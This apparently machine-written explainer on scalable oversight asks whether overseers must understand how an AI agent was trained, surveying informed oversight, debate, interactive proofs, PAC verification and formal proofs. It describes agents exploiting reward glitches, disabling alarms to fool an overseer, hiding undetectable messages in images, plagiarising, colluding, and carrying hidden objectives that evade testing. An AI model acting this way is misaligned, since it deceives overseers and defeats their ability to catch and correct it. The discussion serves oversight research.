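# Must an overseer understand how an AI agent acquired its capabilities?

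## What does it mean to oversee an agent without knowing how it became capable?

An AI agent is a computer system that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as writing and running code, looking up documents, or operating other software. Its overseer is the person, team, or other AI system that judges its actions and can reward, correct, or reject them. Oversight is easiest when the overseer could have done the job unaided. It gets harder with a stronger agent, meaning one with abilities or knowledge the overseer lacks. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant to keep oversight reliable as agents become more capable than their overseers.

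An overseer usually cannot say how an AI agent acquired its abilities. They arose in training, through an enormous number of small automatic adjustments, rather than from instructions that someone wrote. Other AI systems increasingly supply the training material or do part of the training. Researchers disagree about whether an overseer who lacks this knowledge can still validate the agent's behaviour, that is, reach justified confidence that the behaviour is acceptable.

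### Abilities that nobody designed

Most current agents are built around a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. The developers start with more or less random parameters and choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a batch of examples. An algorithm called gradient descent then calculates which way to change each parameter slightly to lower the loss, and changes them all at once. Each update replaces the parameters θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L(θ) is the loss and η is a small step size. The algorithm repeats this with new examples, often millions of times. The developers choose the data, the loss and the layout of the network, but they don't choose how the finished network solves the task, and often they don't know how it does.

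Reinforcement learning adjusts the same parameters using a different signal. The agent tries something, a program or a human judge scores the attempt (the reward), and the update makes high-scoring actions more likely. This requires someone or something to recognise success, but nobody has to demonstrate the task, so an agent can become better at it than anyone who trained it. The agent can also become good at the wrong thing. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a learner that is rewarded for its score in a video game. If it finds a glitch that yields very high scores, it will exploit the glitch and ignore the parts of the game the programmers cared about. More capable learners are better at finding such loopholes, so an increase in capability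 can make an agent less likely to do what the programmers wanted.

In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a simplified example of the same thing. Someone searches through simple programs until one predicts the labels on a set of images well, then runs that program on a new image. If it outputs "dog", that may be because it has detected a particular curve that is common in images with that label. The program then has correct information about the new image, but the person who ran the search may have no idea what that information is, and their only reason to rely on it is the program's past success.

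Christiano agrees that the overseer could study the training data too, and that this gives some hope. But gradient descent builds knowledge into the agent because that knowledge helps it score well, and an overseer who studies the same data is not guaranteed to extract everything the agent did.

### What there is to understand, and what there is to validate

An overseer might understand the agent's output, which is the answer, program or action it delivers. They might understand the production process, which is the computation the finished agent uses to reach a particular output, including any documents it consults and notes it makes along the way. Or they might understand the acquisition history, which is how the agent acquired its abilities through its data, training objective, sequence of updates and any self-improvement. The production process happens afresh for every output and may take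 seconds, while most of the acquisition history is over before the agent starts work.

A person can know an agent's production process without knowing its acquisition history, or the reverse, though people often confuse the two. Taylor and colleagues mention models so sparse, such as short lists of rules for medical predictions, that a person can inspect everything the model has learned, but not the training procedure behind it. Conversely, a developer might keep a complete log of a training run but be unable to say what the network computes when it answers a question.

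How an agent became capable and how it produces a piece of work are connected through memory. Suppose an agent drafts a legal memorandum. If it looks up an old judgment while drafting, the lookup is part of the production process, and the overseer can find it in the log. If the agent absorbed the judgment during training, the log contains no lookup, and the judgment influences the memorandum through the agent's parameters. Christiano made this point in 2016 about an agent that paints, whose overseer may need to know which earlier works it drew on. He argued that an overseer can check what the agent looked at, but would need new techniques to uncover what it had memorised.

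Knowing how an agent became capable is different from knowing what it can do. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, lists four components of effective oversight of AI agents: adequate knowledge of the system's capabilities and limitations, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over its behaviour, and timely intervention. An overseer could in principle have all four without knowing anything about the agent's training. It is less clear that the overseer could learn enough about the agent's limitations that way, since an agent's failures often come from gaps in its training data.

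"Validate" can also mean several things. An overseer may want to validate a single output, such as a proof or a patch to a program. It may want to validate average behaviour, so that the agent does acceptable work on typical tasks with only occasional mistakes. Or it may want to validate the worst case, so that no input the agent could meet would lead it to do something disastrous, whatever aims training has given it. Taylor and colleagues refer to this last standard when they ask for guarantees of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes."

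The research also divides between average-case and worst-case behavior. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), a podcast interview about a project that used a classifier to filter a text generator's outputs, Ziegler splits the alignment problem into overseeing what a system does and avoiding catastrophes, a split he credits to Christiano. The filter checks one output at a time, drawing samples from the generator until the classifier accepts one. How far to trust the accepted sample depends on how the classifier behaves on its worst inputs, so a check on single outputs can depend on the checker's worst-case reliability.

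Crossing the things to understand with the things to validate gives nine questions.

| If the overseer understands... | Validating one output | Validating average behaviour | Validating the worst case, including aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output | Can the overseer recognise a bad result on sight? | Do scores on a sample of results carry over to the rest? | Could any number of good results rule out a rare disaster? |
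| The production process | Did the agent get here by an acceptable route? | Does the agent score well by doing the task, or by seeming to? | Is there an input on which the same machinery would do harm? |
| The acquisition history | Did something in training affect what this result is worth? | How closely do today's tasks resemble the training tasks? | Could training have instilled an aim the agent has had no occasion to act on? |

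The question "Must the overseer understand?" can have a different answer in each cell of the table. Someone who wants one completed Sudoku grid checked needs only the table's top left cell, and how the solver learned Sudoku is irrelevant. Someone deciding whether to give an agent standing access to a hospital's records has to consider the right-hand column. A spotless record is weaker evidence there than it looks, because the agent could have a hidden objective, which is an aim that it acquired in training and that its ordinary behaviour does not show. Much of the disagreement in this field comes from people having different cells in mind.

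### Iterated amplification and HCH

Much of the theory developed around Christiano's proposal of iterated amplification, in which the overseer is supposed to become more capable along with the agent. A person first trains a model, A₀, to imitate or satisfy them on simple tasks. The person then takes on harder tasks by dividing them among many copies of A₀. Together they are slower than A₀ alone but should be more capable, and they oversee the training of the next model, A₁. Copies of A₁ then help to oversee A₂, and so on. *My understanding of how IDA works*, a personal wiki page on the scheme, says that in the later stages a team of copies of the previous model, coordinated by one of them, assembles the data on how to rate the next model's actions. By then the team asks the human only narrow questions, none of which requires understanding the overall strategy. Such an overseer takes more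 resources to run than the agent. Christiano thinks this is acceptable if training uses the overseer rarely enough; an overseer that takes ten times the agent's resources should have to judge fewer than one in ten of its actions.

HCH (a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH") is the ideal that this procedure is meant to approximate. In HCH, a person answering a question may pass sub-questions to copies of themselves, each copy may do the same, and the tree of consultations can grow as large as the question requires. No single person has to understand the whole answer, and it is an open question whether the tree as a whole does. *Towards formalizing universality* asks whether large enough teams of humans can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some kinds of reasoning work but are fundamentally impossible for humans to understand. Christiano believes the safety of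 iterated amplification depends largely on HCH having a property he calls ascription universality, which roughly means being at least as well informed as any simpler computation it has to judge.

If that holds, the human's ignorance of how the hundredth model became capable may do no harm, because the human no longer oversees it alone. Otherwise, at some stage a model has information that its overseer cannot find out, and the overseer starts giving high ratings to the wrong things.

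### Informed oversight

Informed oversight is the problem of giving an overseer access to everything the agent knows that bears on how good its action is. Christiano raised it in 2016, in posts about turning human preferences into a reward, and listed it among the harder obstacles. He argued that the process behind a decision may contain important information about the decision's quality, and that an overseer who discards that information can give a high reward to a very bad decision.

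Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a short wiki entry from March 2016, states the problem more formally. A strong agent B, with a utility function U, oversees a weaker agent A. A produces an action y and receives a reward B(y), which is B's estimate of how good y is. If A cannot foresee any error in that estimate, maximising B(y) and maximising U(y) are equivalent as far as A can tell, so A has the right incentive. This can fail because A, while choosing y, may have thoughts that B never has. For example, suppose A solves a large Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and outputs only part of its completed grid. B can solve the puzzle too, but most of B's solutions will not match A's partial grid, so B cannot tell whether it belongs to any full solution.

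The overseer here is smarter than the agent. The problem did not begin as a worry about superhuman agents, and making the overseer more intelligent does not remove it. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system A that generates pictures of cats and a system B that must make sure A is not hiding messages in them for a third system, C. The lowest-order bits of an honest picture would be random anyway, so if A hides a message there encrypted with C's public key, and B does not have C's private key, B has no effective way to detect it, however intelligent B is. A commenter on the Arbital entry points out that the Sudoku agent can prove its solution is correct by revealing the full grid, while a short proof can show that a picture contains a message but not that it contains none. Asking the agent to explain itself therefore helps with the Sudoku but does little to rule out hidden messages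 in the pictures.

The MIRI agenda made informed oversight one of its eight research topics. It asked how developers can train a system to take actions that its overseers can assess accurately, which moved some of the burden onto the agent. Taylor and colleagues also separated the topic from scalable oversight, which then meant only supervising well when human feedback is expensive. Informed oversight concerns systems that are complex and potentially deceptive, even if feedback is free. Christiano proposed having the agent output a report along with each action and training it to make the report informative even when that lowers the action's score. The agenda objects that nobody knows what form of report would be open-ended enough to expose an offence the designers had not thought of.

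Christiano's 2019 restatement requires the overseer to know everything the agent knows about the merits of an action, which is a stronger requirement than being more capable in general. Suppose an agent defends a computer network, and its overseer rewards it whenever there seems to have been no attack. The agent then looks for actions that will lead the overseer to conclude that nothing happened, such as disabling the alarms. Showing the overseer all the data the agent sees would not fix this, because a stream of bits can look innocuous to anyone who does not understand what the agent understands about it.

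In all of these versions, training matters because the agent's knowledge came from it, and examining the data might help the overseer learn what the agent knows. The overseer doesn't have to know the acquisition history for its own sake.

### Why not reject whatever one does not understand?

Wei Dai, who has questioned Christiano's proposals at length, suggested that the overseer give a low score to any action whose rationale it cannot see. That would limit the agent to the overseer's level for a while, but amplification would raise that level later.

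Christiano answered that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover. Suppose the agent defending the network learns that an odd pattern of traffic tends to come before a break-in, and blocks it. This helps, but nobody can explain why, so an overseer who rejects unexplained actions will never allow it. Amplification may not solve this, because by the time the overseer can work out the reason, the agent may be able to find better actions with even more obscure reasons. Christiano thinks such regularities are very important to how humans act intelligently, so rejecting these actions could make agents much less useful, which would give an advantage to developers who did not impose the rule.

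Dai asked why the overseer could not simply approve the action after observing that it gets good results. Christiano thought this would give up the protection the rule was supposed to provide. An overseer who accepts "it worked" as a reason is again exposed to an agent that knows why the result only looked good. Christiano also doubted that overseers can apply the rule at all, because practically every action has many consequences that people understand and many that they don't, so actions can't be sorted on that basis.

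The argument about lost performance concerns competitiveness, and nobody in the exchange estimated the size of the loss. An overseer who can accept a weaker agent, perhaps for a few high-stakes decisions, could still reject plans it does not understand. This would not be a complete defence, because a harmful plan can have an ordinary explanation.

Researchers disagree about what oversight requires. Some hold that checking outputs can be enough, at least for tasks where judging a result is much easier than producing it. Christiano holds that the overseer must know everything the agent knows that bears on how good an action is. Others, including the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, hold that the overseer must follow the training itself, since inspecting the finished agent may miss what training has built into it.

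## When is it enough to check the result?

In October 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole gave a talk to the American Mathematical Society about the number 2^67 − 1. Édouard Lucas had shown in 1876 that this number has smaller factors, but he could not find them. Cole worked out the number on the blackboard and got 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. Then he moved to the other side of the board, multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 by hand, and got the same result. He sat down without having said a word, and later said that finding the factors had taken him "three years of Sundays".

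Nobody in the audience needed to know how Cole had found the factors. Anyone who doubted him could repeat the multiplication, and the result would be the same even if he had guessed the factors or copied them from someone else. Computer scientists use the word "certificate" for evidence that a person can check without trusting its source. Cole's certificate establishes only that the two numbers multiply to 2^67 − 1. Whether both factors are prime needs a separate check.

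If an agent's answer comes with a certificate, meaning evidence that lets the overseer verify the answer, the overseer can judge whether it is correct without knowing how the agent acquired its capabilities. The case for checking only outputs therefore depends on how many tasks have certificates, or something nearly as good.

### Random checks

A check can be worth having even if it sometimes misses a mistake. Suppose an agent claims to have multiplied two matrices, A and B, which are grids of numbers with n rows and n columns. The textbook method takes about n³ multiplications, or a billion when n is 1,000. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much faster way to check a claimed product C. The overseer draws a random column r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r and then A by the result, and separately multiplies C by r. If C is the product of A and B, then A(Br) equals Cr, so any difference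 means C is wrong. Multiplying a matrix by a column takes about n² multiplications, and the check does this three times, so it takes about three million multiplications instead of a billion.

Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the agent reports 51 instead of 50. The overseer could draw any of four columns:

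| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Mistake missed |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Mistake missed |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Mistake found |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Mistake found |

Half of the possible choices of r expose the mistake, and the share is never lower for larger matrices or more mistakes. If C has a wrong number in its jth column, switching the jth entry of r between 0 and 1 always changes the gap between A(Br) and Cr, so at most one of the two settings can hide the mistake. Each round with a fresh random r therefore at least halves the overseer's chance of missing a mistake, to at most 1/1,024 after ten rounds and less than one in a million after twenty.

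This holds for every wrong matrix, whether it came from a bug or an attempt to deceive. The overseer only has to assume about the agent that it could not predict r when it chose C. An agent that knew r could choose errors that the check would miss.

Most random checks are weaker than Freivalds's method. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an organiser who looks for conflicts in a conference schedule by checking one of its requirements at random. If the schedule has 50 requirements and violates one, each check has only a 2% chance of finding the problem, so the organiser might as well read the whole schedule. Freivalds's method needs few checks because a single wrong number affects the answers to half of the questions the overseer might ask.

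### Questioning an untrusted prover

Some claims have no known short certificate, but an overseer can still test them by asking questions. Suppose a colour-blind person has two balls that look identical to them, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls behind their back, secretly swaps them or doesn't, shows them again, and asks whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, the friend can always tell, but if they are the same, the friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. After twenty correct answers, the colour-blind person can be confident that the colours differ, even though they still can't see the difference.

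In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover that has unlimited computing power and may be dishonest. The procedure must be complete, meaning an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, and sound, meaning no prover has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. Soundness holds for every possible prover, so the verifier doesn't need to know how a particular prover works or how it acquired its capabilities.

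In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that every problem in a class called PSPACE has an interactive proof, according to *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve using an amount of memory that grows as a polynomial in the size of the question, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. Computing the answer by any known method could take longer than the age of the universe, but a prover who had the answer could convince a verifier in a reasonable amount of time. Every problem with an interactive proof is also in PSPACE, so researchers write the result as IP = PSPACE.

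The theorem requires that the claim be precise enough for a computer to settle in principle, that the prover be able to do the work, and that the verifier carry out every step without error. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc drop the last requirement. In their protocol, a person questions a language model about a claim one detail at a time. The person accepts the claim when enough checks have passed, and rejects it if any check fails or the rounds run out. They prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below a level chosen in advance, whatever strategy the model uses.

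Using the theorem requires knowing how often a check would pass a false claim and how often the person would carry out the check incorrectly. Longer reviews also lower the guaranteed chance that a true claim survives. If each round goes right 98% of the time, that chance is only about 67% after twenty rounds. Zhang and colleagues tested the idea only with language models in both roles, so they did not measure how reliable people are. The answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

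### Verifying what a model has learned

An overseer often wants to validate a model's average behaviour as well as single answers. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) gives the example of a seller who supposedly collected a lot of good data and trained a good model on it. The buyer tries the model, finds that it is right 80% of the time, and must then decide whether that is good.

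In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2020), Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues propose that the buyer of a trained model verify the finished model rather than the training. Cryptographers have general methods for proving that a computation was done correctly, which a seller could use to prove that they carried out the training exactly as promised. But the model could still perform badly, either because the seller used poor data or because training sometimes gets stuck on a poor solution, even when the data and the training are both flawless.

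In PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification, a buyer checks a prediction rule supplied by a seller they may not trust. Let L(h) be the probability that a rule h gets a random example wrong, and let L(H) be the lowest error that any rule in some class H can achieve. The buyer should have only a small chance of accepting a rule with L(h) > L(H) + ε, where ε is a small tolerance, even if the seller is dishonest and has unlimited computing power. The buyer can estimate L(h) by trying the rule on about 1/ε² random examples, however complicated the class is. If the buyer already knows that some rule in the class makes no errors, this is all they need. Otherwise, the hard part is finding out how low L(H) is. An error rate of 15% could be excellent or terrible, depending on what the other rules in the class can achieve.

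The seller can sometimes supply a certificate for L(H) too. Suppose every rule in the class uses the same number between 0 and 1, such as a blood measurement, and predicts "ill" above some cut-off and "healthy" below it. The seller points out that 10% of all cases are ill people who measure below 0.4, and another 10% are healthy people who measure above 0.6. Any cut-off low enough to classify one of those ill people correctly would misclassify all of those healthy people. Every rule therefore misclassifies at least one whole group, so it is wrong at least 10% of the time, compared with 15% for the seller's rule. The buyer can confirm both group percentages with a small sample.

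Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to rules made of d cut-offs. The verifier then needs roughly √d examples, while learning a good rule from scratch takes roughly d. For d = 10,000, that is about a hundred examples instead of ten thousand, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The guarantee is a bit looser, since the accepted rule may have up to twice the best possible error, plus ε. They also give a protocol for a much broader class, in which the prover looks up labels for inputs that the verifier chooses. The verifier includes some inputs whose labels it already knows, so it can catch a prover that lies.

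However, the same paper describes a class of rules for which verification takes about as many examples as learning. Later work has looked for cases where verification is easier than learning. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) adds protocols for further classes of Boolean functions, and *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) shows that PAC verification is closely related to a form of distribution testing. *Refereed Learning* (2025) addresses the case where an overseer has to evaluate an opaque model without knowing how it was trained.

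PAC verification assumes that the buyer can draw their own correctly labeled examples from the distribution on which they will use the model. If patients at another hospital differ from those in the sample, the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee also covers only average accuracy, so a doctor can't use it to determine whether the prediction for a particular patient is right.

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) propose training a model to prove each of its answers to a human-written verifier. Suppose a model claims that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6. The verifier can confirm that 6 divides both numbers, but there might be a larger common divisor. The model can rule this out by supplying −1 and 3. Since −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6, any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 6, so it can't be larger than 6. Amit and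 colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to compute greatest common divisors and prove its answers in this way.

The verifier is sound in the worst case, meaning that for every input it rejects a wrong answer with high probability, whatever model produced it. The model's ability to produce proofs is guaranteed only on average, so it may sometimes fail to answer correctly or fail to prove a correct answer. An overseer can tolerate these failures if they can ask again or use another model. If the verifier accepts the model's proofs on a fraction β of inputs and has soundness error s, the model is correct on at least a fraction β − s of all inputs.

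One of the two training methods rewards the model only when the verifier accepts the whole exchange. Amit and colleagues say that developers have since widely adopted this method under the name "reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards". It works only if the model can already produce an acceptable proof occasionally, because otherwise the model never gets a reward. The other method trains the model on examples of successful proofs, and has been proved to converge only under mathematical conditions that may not hold for real networks. Above all, someone has to define the correct answer for every input and write a verifier for it.

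### Two agents against each other

A verifier can do more with two provers than with one. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) traces this to the idea that "the verifier can check the provers against each other", as police do when they question suspects separately. Debate also uses two provers, but they have opposite interests and each hears what the other says.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game in which two AI agents receive the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a human judge decides which of them gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training makes each agent better at winning. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and one agent, Alice, proposes Alaska while the other, Bob, proposes Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport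 won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each agent has a reason to bring up whatever would hurt the other most, so the judge doesn't have to weigh every consideration about every destination.

One mathematical example is counting prime numbers. There are six primes up to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims there are seven. Bob disagrees, so Alice has to say how many are in each half. She says four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob challenges the second count. Alice says there is one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob again challenges the second count. She says there is one from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16, and Bob challenges the second count once more. Now Alice has to name 15 or 16 as the prime. If she says 15, the judge notes that 15 = 3 × 5, and Bob wins. The judge has done some addition and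 tested one number. Doubling the range adds only one more round, so the method works for ranges far too large to count through.

In theory, a judge limited to polynomial time can handle problems in NP, which have short certificates, by checking a single agent's answers. Irving and colleagues prove that with optimal play in a debate, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE. They describe this as an analogy, since nobody expects real agents to play optimally. Their proposal depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they regard as an empirical question. In a small test, a classifier saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and having agents compete to convince it raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

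Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly for training, after which the agent can answer questions without a debate. An overseer who relies on such an answer hasn't checked it, and has to trust that earlier debates taught the agent to be honest. The reason for that trust is how the agent was trained. To use debate as a check on outputs, the overseer would have to keep running debates after training, and bear the expense.

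### When the flaw is hard to find

Bob could win the argument about primes because he knew which half contained the lie. But in 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported on debates between people, mostly about simple but counterintuitive physics questions, in which the debater with the wrong answer could build a long, complicated argument that the honest debater had no simple, concise way to rebut. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists this "obfuscated arguments" problem among the known weaknesses of debate.

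Suppose a dishonest debater makes an argument with a hundred steps, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. The honest debater may know for other reasons that the conclusion is wrong. But if they can attack only one step, they have a 1% chance of picking the false one, and otherwise the judge sees them attack a sound step. The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because some true conclusions need them, and a dishonest debater could also claim that an honest argument contains an error they can't locate. Iterated amplification has the same problem. A person who divides a question among copies of a model may include a sub-question that no copy can answer properly, and might have to go through the whole tree of sub-questions to notice.

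*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) suggests that judges should report low confidence when a debate confuses them and, in the worst case, decide only when one side has positively proved its point. This caution protects judges from being confidently wrong but leaves some questions undecided.

In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a protocol called doubly-efficient debate. As Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) summarise it in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the honest debater needs only polynomial computation, and a dishonest debater gains nothing from having exponentially more. The protocol treats the task as a long computation that sometimes requires a human judgement, and only a few of those judgements are needed to catch a false claim. But the honest debater must be able to carry out the computation step by step, so the protocol doesn't help if an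 agent's training has given it good hunches that it can't break down into steps a human could judge.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues addressed obfuscated arguments more directly in 2025, with prover-estimator debate. One agent, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true, without having to find the flaw. The prover then disputes one estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. In the example with a hundred steps, the estimator can give each step a 99% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the whole argument has only about a 37% chance of being sound, and if the prover can't find the false step either, it has no good estimate to dispute.

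The protocol assumes stability, which roughly means that very small changes in these estimates must not change the conclusion. This assumption can fail for long arguments. If the estimator had assigned 99.9% to each step, the same argument would have had about a 90% chance of being sound, and few people can tell 99% from 99.9% by looking at a single step.

### What happens when people and models judge debates

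In 2024 Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debate as a way to help judges answer questions without having the necessary information. Two stronger language models that had the information argued for different answers, and the judge picked one. Judges that were weaker language models chose correctly 76% of the time, compared with 48% for a simple baseline without debate. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% for the baseline. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate.

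These results were encouraging, but the debaters could quote from a text that the judges didn't have, so part of the benefit may have come from the debaters passing on its contents. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal note that the advantage shrinks when judges can read the passage themselves, and that Kenton and colleagues found weak or no effects in 2024 when a weak judge had all the information. An overseer of a stronger agent will often be in the same position as that weak judge, able to read the program or plan but unable to tell whether it is any good.

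Elasky and colleagues therefore tested debate on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, with nothing hidden from the judge. A stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a critic said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with "consultancy", in which the proposer argues alone. They scored the judge using macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones.

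| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) |

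With the first three pairs, the judges' approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling good solutions from bad ones and the judge also checked the critic's claims. With the other two pairs, the critic was only about as good as the judge, and the judge did much less checking when the critic took part, treating the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. Letting the debaters rebut each other made no measurable difference, so one independent critique gave most of the benefit. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but developers can measure whether both conditions hold before they rely on a critic.

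People may be better than models at judging debates. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) bases the finding in its title on five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with language models as judges, using debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. People who were very confident after a debate were also more likely to be right. The result for models doesn't necessarily contradict the gains that Elasky and colleagues found, because a model can check a proposed program by working through an example, while a weaker model may have little to test in a claim about a scientific discovery.

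The gap in ability between debaters and judge also affects how well debate works. Engels and colleagues compared several forms of oversight in 2025, using games such as debate and a search for backdoors in code. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but success rates fell for every form as the overseen system became stronger. Researchers can score judges only on questions with known answers, so the experiments provide little direct evidence about debates on questions that no human can answer.

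### Rewarding answers the judge cannot check

Peer prediction scores agents on how well they can predict one another, without using a judge's opinion of the answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026) explains it with a puzzle. If a circle of radius 1 rolls once around a circle of radius 3, how many times does it rotate? The correct answer is four, since going around the larger circle adds a rotation, but most people say three because that is the ratio of the radii. The question appeared in the American SAT exam in 1982, and the person who set it also got it wrong.

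Suppose Alice and Bob answer a geometry question. Alice says four and predicts that Bob will say three. Bob says three and predicts that Alice will also say three. Only Alice predicted the other's answer correctly, so someone who knows no geometry can guess that she is the expert. The idea is that someone with more information can simulate someone with less, but not the reverse.

This works only if everyone is honest and, in the simplest version, reasons ideally from the same starting beliefs. Qiu, Carroll and Allen show how a dishonest agent would exploit a naive reward. If Alice earns points for predicting Bob and for being hard to predict, she can predict Bob carefully and then answer the actual question at random. In a better version, each agent gives only an answer, and Alice is rewarded according to how much hers helps a third agent, Carol, predict Bob's.

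Two difficulties remain. If Alice knows something that nobody else has any information about, reporting it won't help anyone predict Bob, so she has no incentive to do so. Alice, Bob and Carol might also collude. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large and varied group of agents to make both problems less likely, but they call this a heuristic, not a robust solution.

The missing incentive matters for informed oversight, which is hardest when one agent knows something that no one else does. Agents can also share a mistake. If Alice and Bob learned from the same textbooks, both might say three and predict three, and the method would not detect the error. An overseer who wants a varied group therefore has some reason to ask what data the agents learned from, even though the scoring rule doesn't use that information.

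### Mathematics that a computer can check

Mathematics allows a stricter check. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, and a person who trusts the checker doesn't have to trust the author. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had written (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many come with proofs in Lean, a widely used proof assistant. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

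The model's training has no bearing on whether its Lean proofs are valid, just as Cole's Sundays had no bearing on whether his multiplication was correct. The reader still has to check that the formal theorem means what the manuscript claims. Zhang and colleagues point out that a system that turns informal proofs into formal ones may prove a different theorem from the one the author intended. A wrong definition or an extra assumption can cause this, and a proof assistant won't detect it, because the proof of the altered theorem is correct. But reading a theorem's statement and definitions usually takes far less work than reading its proof.

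Mathematicians have to read the other manuscripts and look for gaps in the arguments, as they would with a human author. With hundreds of papers, they may have to decide which to read first, and the model's record on the formalised results could help them decide.

### When nobody can state what to check

Even a formal proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. Suppose an agent writes a list-sorting program with a machine-checked proof that it always returns the same items in ascending order. If the formal statement doesn't cover network access, the program could send each list to a stranger and the proof would still be valid. The overseer can add a requirement about network access, but still has to think of everything else the program might do.

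A guarantee about average behaviour has a similar gap. If a model does harm on one input in a million, an overseer who tests it on several thousand random inputs will almost certainly see nothing wrong. The model's error rate is very low, so a PAC verifier would be right to accept it. An agent with a hidden objective could behave this way if it would act on that objective only in very rare circumstances.

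Acceptable behaviour is even harder to define for an agent with standing access to a hospital's records. Zhang and colleagues restrict their theorems to statements that are definitely true or false, and Amit and colleagues need a definition of the correct output for every input. The hospital can forbid the agent to delete files or send them outside the building, but it can't list in advance every circumstance in which an ordinary action, such as showing a record to a relative, would be wrong. Debate doesn't need such a list, because a human judge considers each case. The judge does have to recognise unacceptable behaviour when an agent points it out, and at least one of the agents has to know about it and have a reason to report it.

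## Can the same behaviour mean different things depending on how it was learned?

Cole's claim was only about numbers. A painter who calls a picture original is making a claim about where it came from, and looking at the picture may not show whether that claim is true.

In Christiano's plagiarism example, an overseer rewards a painting agent for pictures that are both good and original. The agent can try to make something new, or it can take an obscure picture and change it a little. If the overseer doesn't recognise the source, the copy gets the same reward as an original would. Copying is also easier, so training will tend to produce an agent that copies.

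The overseer could be a much better painter than the agent and still miss the copying, because it doesn't know which picture the agent copied. Anyone who has that picture can compare the two in a minute. An honest agent can't prove its picture is original in the same way, since nothing in the picture shows that there isn't an older one like it.

### One query or a thousand

Christiano also described the problem using an oracle, a black box that answers queries without revealing how it works. A small version of his model shows how large the gap between agent and overseer can be.

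Let x be a string of ten bits, such as 0110100111. The agent's task is to find a much longer string y for which a black box returns x. The honest method is to try one y after another. There are 1,024 possible ten-bit strings, so each attempt has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, and the agent needs about 1,024 queries on average. But there is also a second box, which corresponds to the library of existing art. If the agent sends it x and any 80-bit key, it returns a y that works, so the agent can make up a key and get its answer in one query.

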